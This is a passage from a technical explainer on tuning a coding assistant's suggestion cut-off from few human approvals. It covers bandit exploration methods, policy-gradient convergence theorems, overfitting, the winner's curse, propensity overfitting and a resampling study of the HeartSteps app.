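where n is the number of times the program has tried the action and t is the number of decisions so far. After 20 decisions the bonus is 0.77 for both actions, so A scores 1.17 and B scores 1.37, and the program chooses B. Each further trial of B shrinks B's bonus, while A's grows slightly. If programmers approve of three of the next six displays of B, A's score is 1.21 and B's is 1.20, and the program tries A again. No randomness is involved, and the bonus keeps bringing A back however unlucky its first trials were.

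Thompson sampling chooses each action with the probability that it is the best one, given the responses so far. The program begins by treating every approval rate between 0 and 1 as equally likely. The plausible rates for A, after 4 approvals and 6 refusals, form a distribution with a mean of 0.42, while the mean for B is 0.58. Before each decision, the program draws one plausible rate from each distribution and takes the action with the higher draw. In this example, it would choose A about 20% of the time. If each action later had 100 responses that matched its true rate, the program would choose B only about 8% of the time, and this share would keep falling as responses accumulated.

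| Method | A (4 of 10) | B (6 of 10) | Chance that the next choice is A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0 |
| Epsilon-greedy, ε = 0.1 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 5% |
| UCB | 1.17 | 1.37 | 0, but A returns after about six more trials of B |
| Thompson sampling | random draw, mean 0.42 | random draw, mean 0.58 | 20% |

A program could apply any of these methods to the cut-off itself by treating a few values as separate actions and keeping one value for a whole session. In the example with four levels of confidence, the two best hard cut-offs, 0.50 and 0.40, differ by only 0.0125 in average reward per suggestion. It would take about 8,300 suggestions at each cut-off for that difference to reach two standard errors. Choosing the worse of the two would also lose little reward, so a small team might reasonably stop testing once it had ruled out the worst values.

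### How policy gradient explores

Policy gradient does not count how often it has tried each action, and it explores only through the randomness of its policy. In its usual form for bandits, each action has its own setting, and the softmax function turns these settings into probabilities. With two actions, softmax is the S-shaped curve of the soft rule, applied to the difference between their settings. Baudry and colleagues point out that policy gradient's choices also depend on the order in which the rewards arrived, which makes it harder to analyse than UCB or Thompson sampling.

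Suppose A and B start with equal probabilities, the program chooses B, and the programmer approves. At a learning rate of 0.5, the probability of B rises from 50% to 62%. At a rate of 5, it rises to 99.3%, and A then appears about once in 150 decisions. A refusal counts as 0 and changes nothing, so further responses to B can raise its probability but never lower it. The program tries A again only by chance, because it has nothing like UCB's bonus to favour it.

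#### The entropy bonus

A common way to keep a policy random for longer is to reward randomness itself. The entropy of a policy is

H = −Σ π(a) ln π(a)

The policy's entropy, H, is 0 when it always takes the same action and highest when all actions are equally likely. With an entropy bonus, the program maximises J + βH instead of expected reward J alone, where β sets the size of the bonus. If each action has its own setting, the best policy chooses each action with probability proportional to exp(average reward / β). If the approval rates are 0.6 for action A and 0.5 for action B, the policy chooses A 73% of the time when β is 0.1 and 99.3% of the time when β is 0.02.

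*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the choice of β, the weight on the entropy bonus, as a compromise. If β is too large, the policy stays too random to use what it has learned, and if it is too small, the policy may stop exploring early. One option is to reduce β during training. *Yahtzee* (2026), which credits the bonus to Williams and Peng (1991), describes a program that learns a dice game with many stable but inferior strategies, such as always trying for five of a kind. The program keeps the bonus constant at first, then lowers it steadily until near the end of training.

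*Exploration-Preserving Policy Optimization* (2026) explains that when a policy has separate settings for its average action and its spread, the bonus directly changes only the spread. The coding assistant's rule, by contrast, has one cut-off and a fixed steepness, so the bonus can raise entropy only by moving the cut-off towards the confidence levels where most suggestions lie. With the four levels in the example, the bonus alone would move the cut-off to about 0.50, which happens to be near the best soft cut-off of 0.46. If most suggestions had a confidence of 0.30, the bonus would pull the cut-off down towards that level, although programmers accept only 10% of those suggestions.

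Evidence that the bonus improves the final policy is mixed. *Exploration-Preserving Policy Optimization* concludes from earlier work, including a 2019 study by Ahmed and others, that the bonus's value depends on the task and the initial policy. In experiments on training language models to reason, *Reward Budgeting Reduces Premature Convergence in Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning* (2026) found that raising entropy early did not by itself raise the level at which performance plateaued. Low entropy can therefore be a sign that a policy has settled too early without being the cause.

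### Committing too early

A baseline can affect both the variance of the update and how quickly a policy commits to one action. Chung, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond variance reduction*, separated the two effects with a bandit whose three actions always give rewards of 1, 0.7 and 0. They compared two baselines, one 0.5 above the baseline that minimises the variance and one 0.5 below it, which by symmetry give updates of equal variance.

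With the lower baseline, policies quickly settled on a single action, and some of the 15 runs chose the one that pays 0.7. With the higher baseline, every run reached the best action, though sometimes more slowly. Most rewards exceed a low baseline, so the update is usually positive and makes the program more likely to repeat what it just did, whereas a high baseline usually makes the update negative and repetition less likely. Chung and colleagues also prove that in one three-action bandit, the baseline with the lowest variance can make the policy settle permanently on a wrong action, while another with higher variance always leads to the right one.

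Most of these results concern natural policy gradient, whose update divides by the probability of the chosen action. In a simpler bandit with rewards of 1 and 0 and a baseline of −1, between 5% and 22% of 100 runs ended on the worse action, depending on the step size. Ordinary policy gradient is safer, and the researchers prove that it converges in this two-action case, but they report similar differences between baselines for it too.

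*Understanding the Effect of Stochasticity in Policy Optimization* (Mei, Dai and colleagues, 2021) defines a "committal rate" to measure how quickly a method commits to an action. Suppose the program samples the same action a at every step. The committal rate for a is the largest power α for which the probability of trying any other action, 1 − π(a), falls at least as fast as 1/t^α after t steps. The paper proves that a method can be certain of reaching the best action only if its committal rate is at most 1 for every worse action.

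The reason is a fact about infinite products. If the chance of trying something else is 1/t at step t, starting from t = 2, the chance of never doing so is

(1 − 1/2)(1 − 1/3)(1 − 1/4)... = 0

so the learner is certain to try another action eventually. If the chance falls as 1/t², the product is

(1 − 1/4)(1 − 1/9)(1 − 1/16)... = 1/2

and half the time the learner repeats the same action forever.

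Ordinary policy gradient with softmax has a committal rate of exactly 1. Its update contains the factor 1 − π(a), so the steps shrink as the probability of action a approaches 1. The coding assistant's soft rule has the same property. If c starts at 0.5 and the learning rate is 0.01, the assistant would still hide about one in 750 suggestions at confidence 0.6 after 1,000 such suggestions in a row had been accepted. Natural policy gradient has an infinite committal rate because its steps do not shrink in this way.

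Mei and colleagues also prove that if a method commits equally fast to good and bad actions and converges faster than 1/t, it has some chance of ending on the wrong action. Their remedy is to run several copies and keep the best. This is easy with a simulator, but with human feedback each copy needs its own approvals. The theory also assumes that an action always gives the same reward, which is far from true of programmers' responses.

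### How small the learning rate must be

*Small steps no more* (2025), also led by Mei, proves that, even with noisy rewards, policy gradient with softmax and one setting per action reaches the best action with probability 1 at any constant learning rate, however large. The proof assumes that rewards are bounded and that no two actions have the same average reward. It first shows that the policy can't sample only one action forever, because of the shrinking steps described above, so at least two actions keep coming up. The average push towards the better ones eventually outweighs the accumulated noise. A further argument shows that the best action is among those that keep coming up.

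Convergence can take a very long time. The researchers simulated four actions with average rewards of 0.2, 0.05, −0.1 and −0.4, using ten runs of a million steps for each learning rate. Every run converged at rates of 1 and 10, but one run at a rate of 100 and three at a rate of 1,000 were still far from the best policy at the end. The theorem guarantees that those runs would eventually recover, but no programmer will give a million responses to get there.

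Baudry and colleagues ask how much reward the learner loses along the way. For two actions, they find a threshold close to the gap Δ between the average rewards. Below it, regret is logarithmic. Above it, there are problems in which regret grows roughly as a power of the number of decisions, T. Twice the threshold gives about √T, and five times gives about T to the power 0.8. They ran 10,000 simulations with Δ = 0.1 and rewards of +1 or −1, and counted the runs that did worse than choosing at random:

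| Decisions | Rate 0.05 | Rate 0.1 | Rate 0.2 | Rate 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 0.7% | 2.3% | 7.6% | 19.9% |
| 10,000 | 0.2% | 1% | 5.4% | 17.6% |
| 20,000 | 0.06% | 0.5% | 3.6% | 15.5% |

Steps can be larger when rewards vary less. If every suggestion had a confidence of 0.6 and programmers accepted 40% of them, Baudry and colleagues' condition for such rewards would allow a learning rate of up to about 0.008 for the cut-off, so the example's rate of 0.01 is slightly too large for the guarantee to apply.

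Their guarantee is of little use when there is little feedback. For Δ = 0.1 and 1,000 decisions, the lowest bound on regret that any learning rate gives is about 49, while choosing at random gives a regret of 50. At 100,000 decisions, a rate of 0.05 gives a bound of about 97, compared with 5,000 for random choice. A designer who doesn't know Δ can set the rate to √(ln T / T), which is 0.083 for 1,000 decisions, but this weakens the guarantee.

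With more than two actions, the known conditions are much stricter. As described earlier, Lattimore showed in March 2026 that regret can grow linearly unless the learning rate is of the order of Δ², where Δ is the gap between the best two actions. He also proved that this rate is sufficient for logarithmic regret over n decisions:

rate ≤ Δ² / (8 ln(2n²))

For Δ = 0.1 and n = 1,000, this is 0.01 / (8 × 14.5), or about 0.00009. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, one decision can move a setting by at most the learning rate, so 1,000 decisions can move it by at most about 0.09. With three actions that start out equally likely, approving the best one 1,000 times in a row would raise its probability from 33% to about 35%. A rate this small is safe because the policy hardly changes, but a small team would learn almost nothing from it.

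Lattimore's model has Gaussian rewards, which vary around their average in a bell shape, and runs in continuous time, so the policy changes at every instant instead of after each response. The discrete-time version, Lattimore (2026), in *A Lyapunov Analysis of Softmax Policy Gradient for Stochastic Bandits*, applies to rewards between 0 and 1 and has a similar condition:

rate ≤ Δ² / (120 D ln(nk))

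Here D is the gap between the best and worst actions and k is the number of actions. For three actions with approval rates of 60%, 50% and 10%, the limit is about 0.00002. This version also allows several actions to tie for best. *Convergence and Regret of the Policy Gradient for Multi-Armed Bandits* (2026) again uses continuous time and proves logarithmic regret for small rates when the best action is unique, even if some of the worse actions tie.

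These results are compatible with *Small steps no more*, because a learner can eventually reach the best action and still choose badly for as long as anyone uses it. The linear regret also requires the number of actions to grow with the logarithm of the number of decisions. It did not appear in Lattimore's simulations with three actions. The choice between showing and hiding has two actions, so the threshold of Baudry and colleagues is a better guide than Δ².

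All these theorems assume that each action has its own setting, but rules usually share settings between situations or actions. *Rethinking the Global Convergence of Softmax Policy Gradient with Linear Function Approximation* (Lin, Mei and colleagues, 2025) shows that sharing can cause a permanent mistake even when the program has the exact average reward for every action. In one example, four actions have rewards of 9, 8, 7 and 6, and two shared weights determine their probabilities from the actions' features. Policy gradient always finds the best action. If the second and third actions swap features, some starting points lead policy gradient to settle on the action with a reward of 8.

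Weights that rank the four actions in the order of their rewards exist in the first case but not in the second. Lin and colleagues prove that under conditions of this kind, convergence at any constant learning rate also holds with shared weights. A designer therefore has to check that the rule can express the right order, because exploration can't correct a rule that is unable to express it.

### What exploration costs people

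In a bandit problem, a bad trial loses only the reward on that decision. With people, a bad trial may also change how they respond afterwards. Unwanted suggestions reduce their trust in later ones, and an annoyed programmer may turn the assistant off. Suppose each trial of a suggestion with confidence 0.30 has a one-in-a-thousand chance of making the programmer turn the assistant off, and that the programmer would otherwise have used it for another 1,000 suggestions with an average reward of 0.125 each. The expected loss from turning it off is then 0.125 per trial, nearly as much as the trial's direct loss of 0.15.

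Some actions are unacceptable even once. An assistant that can delete files should not try deleting them to find out whether people approve. But an ordinary softmax policy gives every action some probability, and an entropy bonus makes rare actions more likely.

People's tastes also change, but the standard bandit problem assumes fixed average rewards. If A has 600 approvals from 1,000 trials and its approval rate then drops to 40%, its overall average takes another 1,000 trials to fall to 50%. Giving more weight to recent responses reveals the drop sooner but leaves less data behind each estimate. New behaviour may also attract approval because it is new, as it did for the chatbot Cobot, so the first few responses to it can be misleading.

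Designers usually limit exploration in three ways, which they can combine.

**A floor on probabilities** keeps the assistant trying every action occasionally. For example, the assistant could show a suggestion with probability 0.05 + 0.9p, where p is the soft rule's own probability, so that showing and hiding each keep a probability of at least 5%. The program must record this adjusted probability as the propensity. The importance weights then never exceed about 1.05. Chung and colleagues prove that sampling every action often enough restores convergence in their bandits. In the coding assistant, though, the floor supplies more responses but doesn't make the cut-off move much faster. When p is close to 0, the weighted policy-gradient update is still small on average, and the program would learn more by using the extra responses to estimate acceptance rates directly.

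**A safe set of actions** restricts what the assistant may try. *Adaptive Bounded Exploration and Intermediate Actions for Data Debiasing* (2025) and its 2021 predecessor study threshold decisions such as lending. They let the decision-maker accept some people below the threshold, but only down to a second, lower limit. Raising that limit reduces the loss from exploration. In the four-level example with a hard cut-off of 0.5, trying hidden suggestions at random loses an average of 0.10 per trial, because half of them have a confidence of 0.30. Trying only those above 0.40 loses 0.05, and these suggestions matter most for deciding whether to lower the cut-off slightly.

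A **trial budget** caps the number of experiments that one person sees in a day or a week. If programmers accept 40% of a certain kind of suggestion, the program needs about 43 responses to distinguish that rate from the break-even 25% by two standard errors. If they accept 20%, it needs about 256. At two trials per working day, one programmer would take about 22 days to supply the 43 responses and 128 days to supply the 256. A team of ten would need about 3 and 13 days, provided that its members want roughly the same thing.

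## How a rule overfits a handful of approvals

When a program tunes a policy on only a few dozen responses, some settings will look good by luck, and the program will tend to choose them. A policy overfits if it earns more approval on the responses used to tune it than on new ones. The difference in approval measures how badly it overfits.

Even a single cut-off can overfit. Suppose the assistant shows ten suggestions at each of the four confidence levels in the running example, where programmers accept 10%, 20%, 40% and 60%. The program picks the hard cut-off that would have earned the most on those 40 responses. Counting one suggestion at each level, that cut-off earns an average of 0.54 on the old responses but 0.46 on new ones. The best cut-off earns 0.50 on new responses. With 100 responses at each level, the chosen cut-off falls short of the best by less than 0.01 on average.

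A rule can overfit when the program runs many updates on one batch of approvals, because every update repeats the same errors. An unlucky batch can still move the cut-off the wrong way if each update uses a fresh batch, but the errors are then independent and tend to cancel. A batch's average reward is a fair estimate for the settings that collected it, but not for the settings the program derives from it.

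Overfitting is also different from choosing the wrong reward. If only acceptances earn a reward, the assistant learns to show every suggestion, which annoys users. This policy also earns the most reward on new responses, so comparing its reward on the tuning data with its reward on new data won't reveal the problem.

### Matching answers by luck

Copilot's old filter had 12 weights, one for each of its 11 features and one for a constant. Suppose a program searches for 12 weights that give the right answer in all of 24 yes-or-no cases. Even if the answers were decided by coin flips, it would succeed half the time.

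This follows from a formula that Cover (1964), in *Classification and Generalization Capabilities of Linear Threshold Units*, used to measure how much such rules can memorise. The geometry behind it is much older, and Cover and Efron trace it to Steiner, who proved the cases of two and three dimensions in 1826. Let L(N, d) be the number of ways of labelling N cases yes or no that a rule with d weights can match exactly. Orhan (2014), in *Cover's Function Counting Theorem (1965)*, derives it by adding one case at a time:

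1. For every labelling that the rule can already match, it can give the new case at least one answer.
2. It can give either answer only if some boundary that separates the earlier cases correctly also passes exactly through the new one. A tiny shift then puts the new case on either side.
3. Making the boundary pass through a given point uses up one weight, so there are L(N, d − 1) labellings of this kind.

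Therefore L(N + 1, d) = L(N, d) + L(N, d − 1), and the solution is

L(N, d) = 2 × Σ (N − 1 choose i), for i from 0 to d − 1

With N = 24 and d = 12, the sum covers exactly half of the binomial coefficients for 23, so the rule can match half of the possible labellings (8,388,608 of 16,777,216).

Cover also asked how much we can learn about the next case from a perfect match. Often we learn nothing, because some weights that match all the earlier answers would show the new suggestion and others would hide it. The last column below gives the chance of such a disagreement, averaged over all the labellings the rule can match.

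| Cases | Coin-flip labellings that 12 weights can match | Chance that the next case is ambiguous |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 100% | almost 100% |
| 18 | 93% | 90% |
| 24 | 50% | 68% |
| 30 | 13% | 51% |
| 36 | 2% | 41% |

These figures require any 12 of the cases to be linearly independent (general position), a condition real cases often don't meet. If two programmers respond differently in identical situations, no rule can match both. Cover also left out natural clustering of the cases and the tendency of some training methods to put the boundary midway between the two groups, both of which make a new case easier to classify.

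A lucky match is also easier when most of the answers are the same. Candès and Sur (2018), in *The Phase Transition for the Existence of the Maximum Likelihood Estimate*, studied large problems with normally distributed features. When the features are unrelated to the answers and yes and no are equally common, a perfect match is possible up to about two cases per weight, as Cover found. When 90% of the answers are the same, the limit is about four. For 12 weights that would be around 47 cases, with only about five disapprovals among them. So a rule that people mostly like is easier to overfit, as well as being slow to improve, as described earlier.

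#### Weights that keep growing

A soft rule has a further problem when it matches every answer perfectly, because no finite set of weights is then best. Suppose a case that should get a yes has a weighted sum of 1, and so a 73% probability of a yes. Doubling every weight raises the probability to 88%, and multiplying every weight by five raises it to 99.3%. Increasing all the weights by the same factor leaves the boundary where it is but makes every matched answer more probable. Statisticians call data that can be matched perfectly in this way separable.

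Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017) proved in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* that ordinary gradient training then increases the weights forever, roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the number of steps. For the cases nearest the boundary, the probability of the opposite answer falls roughly as 1/t, where t is the number of steps. Ignoring constants, that is 1% after 100 steps and 0.01% after 10,000. The error on other data may rise even as the error on the training data keeps shrinking.

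Their proof applies to a program that treats each answer as a correct label. A policy-gradient program that keeps updating on one fixed batch has a similar problem, because it can always raise its estimated reward by making the approved actions more probable and the others less probable. The rule becomes almost deterministic based on two dozen responses, so it stops exploring.

The running example avoids this because its steepness k is fixed at 10. If the program could also tune k, the rule would have two weights and could match 10 of the 32 possible labellings of five suggestions. If those five labels were decided by coin flips, there would then be a 31% chance that tuning pushes k towards infinity.

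### Picking the winner

A program can also overfit by comparing finished rules and keeping the best. Suppose a team tests ten cut-offs in separate sessions, collecting 20 responses for each, and the true approval rate is 70% for all of them. The cut-off with the most approvals will have 17 out of 20 on average, or 85%. About 30% of the time, it will have 90% or more. When the team adopts it, approval falls back to 70%, and people may wrongly conclude that users have changed or that a later update broke something.

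Testing more cut-offs makes the error larger, and collecting more responses for each makes it smaller. With 100 equally good cut-offs and 20 responses each, the top-scoring one appears to get 93% approval. With ten cut-offs and 200 responses each, it appears to get about 75%.

This is the winner's curse. *Valuing Winners* (Berman, Zhang and Zhao, 2026) separates two errors in the winner's estimate. The selective error is the estimate minus the winner's own true average, and the global error is the estimate minus the true average of the best option. The selective error minus the global error is the regret.

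In ten trials each, display B from the previous section got 6 approvals and display A got 4, although B's true rate is 50% and A's is 60%. A team that picks B expects 60% approval. That estimate is 10 points too high for B, but it happens to equal the true rate of A, the best option, so the global error is zero even though the regret is 10 points.

Correcting the estimate doesn't necessarily improve the choice. In simulations, Berman and colleagues found that picking the highest average was the best way to minimise regret, because it bases the choice on all the data. The uncorrected average was the best predictor of the winner's performance only when the options differed by about 0.8 standard deviations. At an approval rate of 70%, that is about 37 percentage points, far more than the difference expected between neighbouring cut-offs. For smaller differences, they recommend cross-fitting,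 which chooses the winner on one part of the data, measures it on another, and then swaps the parts. However, corrections usually make an estimate noisier, so a team may find it harder to tell whether a new rule beats the old one.

#### When a model does the judging

The winner's curse is harder to remove when the rule adapts to each situation and a model predicts the responses that nobody observed. A program might fit a model of acceptance to its logs, choose the settings that the model predicts will earn the most, and report that prediction as the gain. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin, 2026) found 55 papers in *Management Science* over a decade that reported gains from such data-driven policies, and all but two had evaluated the policies with a predictive model.

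One test of the model-based method simulated the assignment of refugees to cities. The simulation closely followed a real programme, but its data were arranged so that no policy could raise employment above what random assignment achieved. The method still produced estimated employment gains of about 60%. Published estimates for the real problem range from 22% to 75%.

Using separate data to train one model for choosing the policy and another for evaluating it avoids this if each model's errors are only random noise. But models trained in the same way make the same systematic errors, for instance because both pull their predictions towards zero where data are scarce. If the first model's errors make a policy look better than it is, the second model will tend to overestimate that policy too. Bastani and colleagues prove that the false gain can be arbitrarily large even when the models are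 accurate on past data and the past decisions were random.

Their result is about the evaluation method and doesn't show that refugee matching fails. After they shared their criticism, one of the teams behind the published estimates established gains without relying on a model's predictions. A predictive model may likewise help choose the coding assistant's cut-off, but the result should be measured on responses that people actually gave.

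### Propensity overfitting

Actual responses can also mislead if the program reuses old records. It then needs importance weights to correct for the settings in use when the records were collected. Swaminathan and Joachims (2015), in *The Self-Normalized Estimator for Counterfactual Learning*, found that a flexible rule can overfit these weights as well as the rewards, and named the problem propensity overfitting.

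Their example has k situations and k possible actions. With their losses turned into rewards, the one right action in each situation earns 2, and every other action earns 1. The old policy chose actions uniformly at random, so each had a propensity of 1/k. A rule that repeats the logged action for each situation therefore gives every record an importance weight of 1 divided by 1/k, which is k. With k = 100 and 20 records from different situations, the rule's estimated reward is at least 100, although no policy can earn more than 2. Its true average reward in those situations is close to 1, because the logged actions were chosen at random and are almost never the right ones.

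The estimate is so high because the rule has concentrated on the logged actions. For a rule chosen without looking at the data, the weights average 1, since high weights where it matches the logged action offset low weights where it doesn't. But for a rule that copies the log, the average weight is 100.

Adding an arbitrary constant to every reward doesn't change how the policies rank, but it can determine whether the learner copies the logged actions or avoids them. Subtracting 2, for example, makes the rewards 0 and −1, so any rule that avoids every logged action gets an estimate of 0, the highest possible.

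The coding assistant can overfit in the same way on the old records from the importance-weight example, in which an acceptance earned 1 and a hidden suggestion 0.25. The old rule showed half of the suggestions, and programmers accepted 40% of those, so the average reward was 0.325. A rule with enough weights to reproduce each of the old rule's random choices gets an importance weight of 2 on every record, which doubles the estimated reward to 0.65. Always showing these suggestions, which is the best policy, earns only 0.40. A rule with 12 weights could reproduce the random choices in 24 records about half the time. A rule with one cut-off mostly can't, because it has to treat suggestions with the same confidence alike.

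#### Dividing by the weights

Swaminathan and Joachims proposed dividing by the total weight instead of the number of records:

estimate = Σ w r / Σ w

This is the self-normalised estimator. It is a weighted average of the rewards people gave, so it always stays within their range. Adding a constant to every reward adds the same constant to the estimate. In the coding example, the rule that copies the log now scores 0.325 instead of 0.65.

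Researchers tested self-normalisation on four classification tasks in which a program assigns several labels to each item and learns only how many it got wrong. Self-normalisation reduced the error on new items by 4% to 14%. On one task, the average weight of the rule learned with the conventional estimator was 0.03 when the researchers shifted the losses to be positive and 5.4 when they shifted them to be negative. With the self-normalised estimator, it was above 0.8 in both cases. On another task, shifting the losses to be positive made the conventional method worse than random guessing.

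Self-normalisation doesn't prevent ordinary overfitting. A flexible rule can match only the records that people approved of, which makes its estimate perfect. A good rule may also match no records, so its estimate is zero divided by zero. In the example with 100 situations, 20 records have only an 18% chance of containing at least one right action. Swaminathan and Joachims therefore kept a penalty on rules whose estimates vary a lot from record to record. Errors were higher on all four tasks without it.

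#### What followed

Dividing by the total weight is awkward for large datasets because the program can't split the calculation into small batches. *Optimal Baseline Corrections for Off-Policy Contextual Bandits* (Gupta, Jeunen and colleagues, 2024) describes how BanditNet, a 2018 method, solved this by subtracting a suitable constant, or baseline, from every reward. The paper shows that several other corrections also amount to subtracting a baseline when the aim is to learn a policy, and derives a formula for the baseline that minimises variance. In its simulations of recommendation systems, this baseline gave faster learning and more accurate estimates than self-normalisation.

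Self-normalisation has had mixed results in estimating how well a given policy performs. In *Adaptive Doubly Robust Off-Policy Evaluation for Ranking Policies under Diverse User Behavior* (2026), it reduced the mean squared error of one estimator from 315 to 10.6 for rankings of 14 items, but introduced some bias. *Uncertainty Quantification and Causal Considerations for Off-Policy Decision Making* (2025) reports that it helped when some weights were very large, but sometimes made little difference or slightly increased the error. *Additive Control Variates Dominate Self-Normalisation in Off-Policy Evaluation* (2026) concludes that subtraction works better.

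Another way to avoid the problem is to predict rewards instead of adjusting the policy directly. *Offline Contextual Bandits with Overparameterized Models* (2020) compared both approaches with large neural networks. Networks trained to maximise weighted reward fitted the random actions in the log, while networks trained to predict reward did not, because the best reward predictor is the same whichever actions were randomly chosen. The coding assistant would therefore estimate the acceptance rate in each situation and show a suggestion if the estimate is above 25%.

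### A few people, or one week

A rule can also fit its data well, pass a test on more data from the same source, and still fail for everyone else. Suppose ten programmers see suggestions with confidence 0.45. Two of them accept 60% of these suggestions, and the other eight accept 10%. The average programmer therefore accepts 20%, which is below the break-even rate. But the two enthusiasts use the assistant constantly and supply 80 responses each, while the others supply five.

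Across all 200 responses, the acceptance rate is 50%, so the program lowers the cut-off. Eight of the ten programmers then get suggestions they reject nine times out of ten. Another 200 responses in the same proportions would only increase the statistical confidence in the lower cut-off. Cobot guarded against this kind of imbalance by keeping separate weights for each user.

Whether this counts as overfitting depends on which new cases matter. If the two enthusiasts will also receive 80% of future suggestions, 50% is the right forecast for the average suggestion, but still wrong for the average programmer or a new team.

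Repeated responses from the same person also add less information than responses from different people. If ten programmers give 20 responses each, and any two responses from the same person have a correlation of 0.1, the 200 responses estimate the average acceptance rate about as precisely as 69 independent ones.

A short test over-represents frequent users. Suppose half of all users open the editor every day and half open it once a week. A one-day test includes all the daily users but only a seventh of the weekly ones, so seven in eight participants are daily users. Wang, Gupta and colleagues (2019) showed mathematically in *On Heavy-user Bias in A/B Testing* that heavy users can contribute substantially to the difference between a short experiment and what happens after release, and proposed a correction based on resampling. A short test also covers only one kind of work. A cut-off tuned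 in the week before a release, when programmers are mostly fixing bugs, may suit them less when they start a new project.

### Are simple rules safe?

A common argument for short rules is that they have too few settings to overfit. There is a standard way to check this. Suppose a team judges K candidate rules on the same n cases, and people have labelled every case fully, so that the team knows whether they would approve of showing the suggestion and whether they would approve of hiding it. With probability at least 1 − δ, every candidate's measured approval rate is within

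ε = √(ln(2K/δ) / (2n))

of its true rate. This comes from Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far an average can stray by chance, applied to all K candidates at once. With δ = 0.05, it gives:

| Candidate rules | Uncertainty with 100 cases | Cases needed for 5 points |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14 points | 740 |
| 20 | 18 points | 1,340 |
| 1,000 | 23 points | 2,120 |

With 20 candidates and 100 cases, each approval rate is uncertain by 18 points in either direction. Testing only one candidate would reduce that uncertainty by less than 5 points, so having fewer candidates doesn't make up for having too few cases.

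Full labels are also rare. If the cases come from a log in which the assistant showed half the suggestions at random, a hard rule's choice matches the logged one in about half the records, and each match gets a weight of 2. This doubles the range of possible values and raises the number of cases needed for 20 candidates to about 5,350. *Counterfactual Risk Minimization* (Swaminathan and Joachims, 2015) proves a bound for such logs that also accounts for how much the weighted rewards vary. Its constants are so large that, even for a single rule with weights of at most 2, it guarantees nothing with fewer than 160 records.

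These bounds are pessimistic because they must hold for any set of rules, including rules that disagree about every case. Two neighbouring cut-offs disagree only about the suggestions that fall between them, so chance affects both in much the same way and the comparison is less noisy.

#### What simplicity buys

The number of decision patterns a rule can produce on the data is a better guide to overfitting than the number of candidates. Given 100 suggestions with different levels of confidence, a single cut-off can show or hide them in only 101 ways. By Cover's formula, a rule with 12 weights can do so in about 290 trillion ways. This is why the single cut-off at the start of this section lost only 0.04 of a possible 0.50 with 40 responses.

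The number of settings matters only because it usually limits how many patterns of decisions a rule can produce. A rule that shows a suggestion whenever sin(wx) is positive has one setting, w, but with no limit on w, it can match any labelling of any number of suitably spaced cases.

A simple rule can also overfit if the designer chooses it from many candidates. A designer who tries five sets of features with each of four ways of coding the reward, then publishes the best cut-off, has compared at least 20 candidates. Anyone who sees only the final rule will underestimate how well it could have fitted the data by chance.

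#### What it costs in fit

A simple rule may be unable to express the best policy. Suppose the assistant handles two programming languages equally often. In the first, programmers accept 10%, 20%, 40% and 60% of suggestions at the four levels of confidence, as before. In the second, the program's confidence is too low, and they accept 20%, 40%, 60% and 80%. With one suggestion at each level, the best shared cut-off earns a total reward of 0.75, averaged across the two languages, while the best pair of separate cut-offs earns 0.775.

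With 40 responses spread evenly over the languages and levels, the shared cut-off and the separate cut-offs both score about 0.71 on new cases. Separate cut-offs fit better in principle, but each is tuned on only 20 responses, and chance errors cancel the advantage. With 400 responses, the separate cut-offs score about 0.76, which the shared one can't reach with any amount of data. A team with few responses therefore loses little by starting with the shared cut-off, but it should expect to switch to separate ones as it collects more.

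### Detecting it

The most direct check is to run the finished rule on fresh cases. A team that has already chosen one rule needs about 320 new responses to measure an approval rate near 70% to within 5 points, by the usual normal approximation. If the old assistant recorded its propensities, the team can instead apply importance weights to part of the log set aside before tuning. Bastani and colleagues call this the gold standard when past decisions were random, though its estimates can be very noisy. *Beating the Winner's Curse via Inference-Aware Policy Optimization* (2025) accounts for the likely noise when choosing the policy, so that a real improvement is more likely to show up in the later test.

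Fresh cases stay fresh only once. If the team tests ten cut-offs on them and keeps the best, the winner's curse returns.

The average importance weight can also warn of overfitting, and checking it requires no new responses. If it is far from 1 for the tuned rule, the rule has probably learned to copy or avoid the logged decisions. A value near 1 doesn't rule out the other kinds of overfitting.

To find out whether a rule suits people who didn't help to tune it, the team can leave out one programmer at a time, tune on the rest, and test on the one left out. In the example with two enthusiasts, the acceptance rate averaged over the people left out would be about 20%, compared with the pooled rate of 50%, so the problem would be obvious. The team can also leave out the most recent week to test whether the rule still works as things change over time.

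#### Did the program personalise, or was it luck?

Resampling helps when there are too few responses to set any aside for testing. The team simulates many datasets without the effect it hopes to find, runs the whole learning method on each, and counts how often the result looks as good as the result on the real data.

*Did we personalize?* (Ghosh, Kim and colleagues, 2023) applied this to HeartSteps, a trial of a mobile app for people with high blood pressure. The app decided up to five times a day whether to suggest that the user be active. It used a form of Thompson sampling, learned separately for each of the 91 users, and the reward was the number of steps the user took in the next half hour.

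For 18 of the 63 users with enough data, the program predicted at least 90% of the time that sending a suggestion was better than not sending one, or the reverse. This consistency may not mean that the program had learned what suited those users.

The researchers then simulated each user 500 times with suggestions that had no effect on activity, and reran the program each time. In about 20% of these simulated trials, the number of consistent users was more extreme than 18. The count of 18 could therefore easily have come from the program's random choices.

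Counting the two directions separately gave a different answer. In the real trial, the program favoured sending suggestions for 17 of the 18 users, and none of the 500 simulated trials produced that many. Luck tended to make the program decide that suggestions didn't help. For 13 of the 18, the individual result was also very unlikely to be luck. The researchers separated the directions only after the combined count, which usually calls for caution, but the timing of that choice doesn't easily explain a result beyond all 500 simulations.

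They also asked whether the program had learned to treat the same user differently in different situations. Its treatment appeared to vary with how variable the user's recent activity was and whether the user was at home or work, and both patterns were stronger than in any simulation. It also appeared to respond to some users' engagement with the app, which the designers had expected to matter. But the simulations without any such effect produced even more users with that pattern, so the apparent response to engagement was probably chance.

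The simulations assume that a simple linear formula describes how people respond, and they vary only the program's random choices. They reuse each user's recorded circumstances and the unexplained part of each response, so they can't show whether the same patterns would appear in another group of users or another season.

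## Methods that learn more from few approvals

A team with only a few dozen approvals can still improve its rule by adding information from old records, other people's responses and the existing rule, which somebody presumably set for a reason. It can also ask questions whose answers carry more information than a yes or no.

### Holding back

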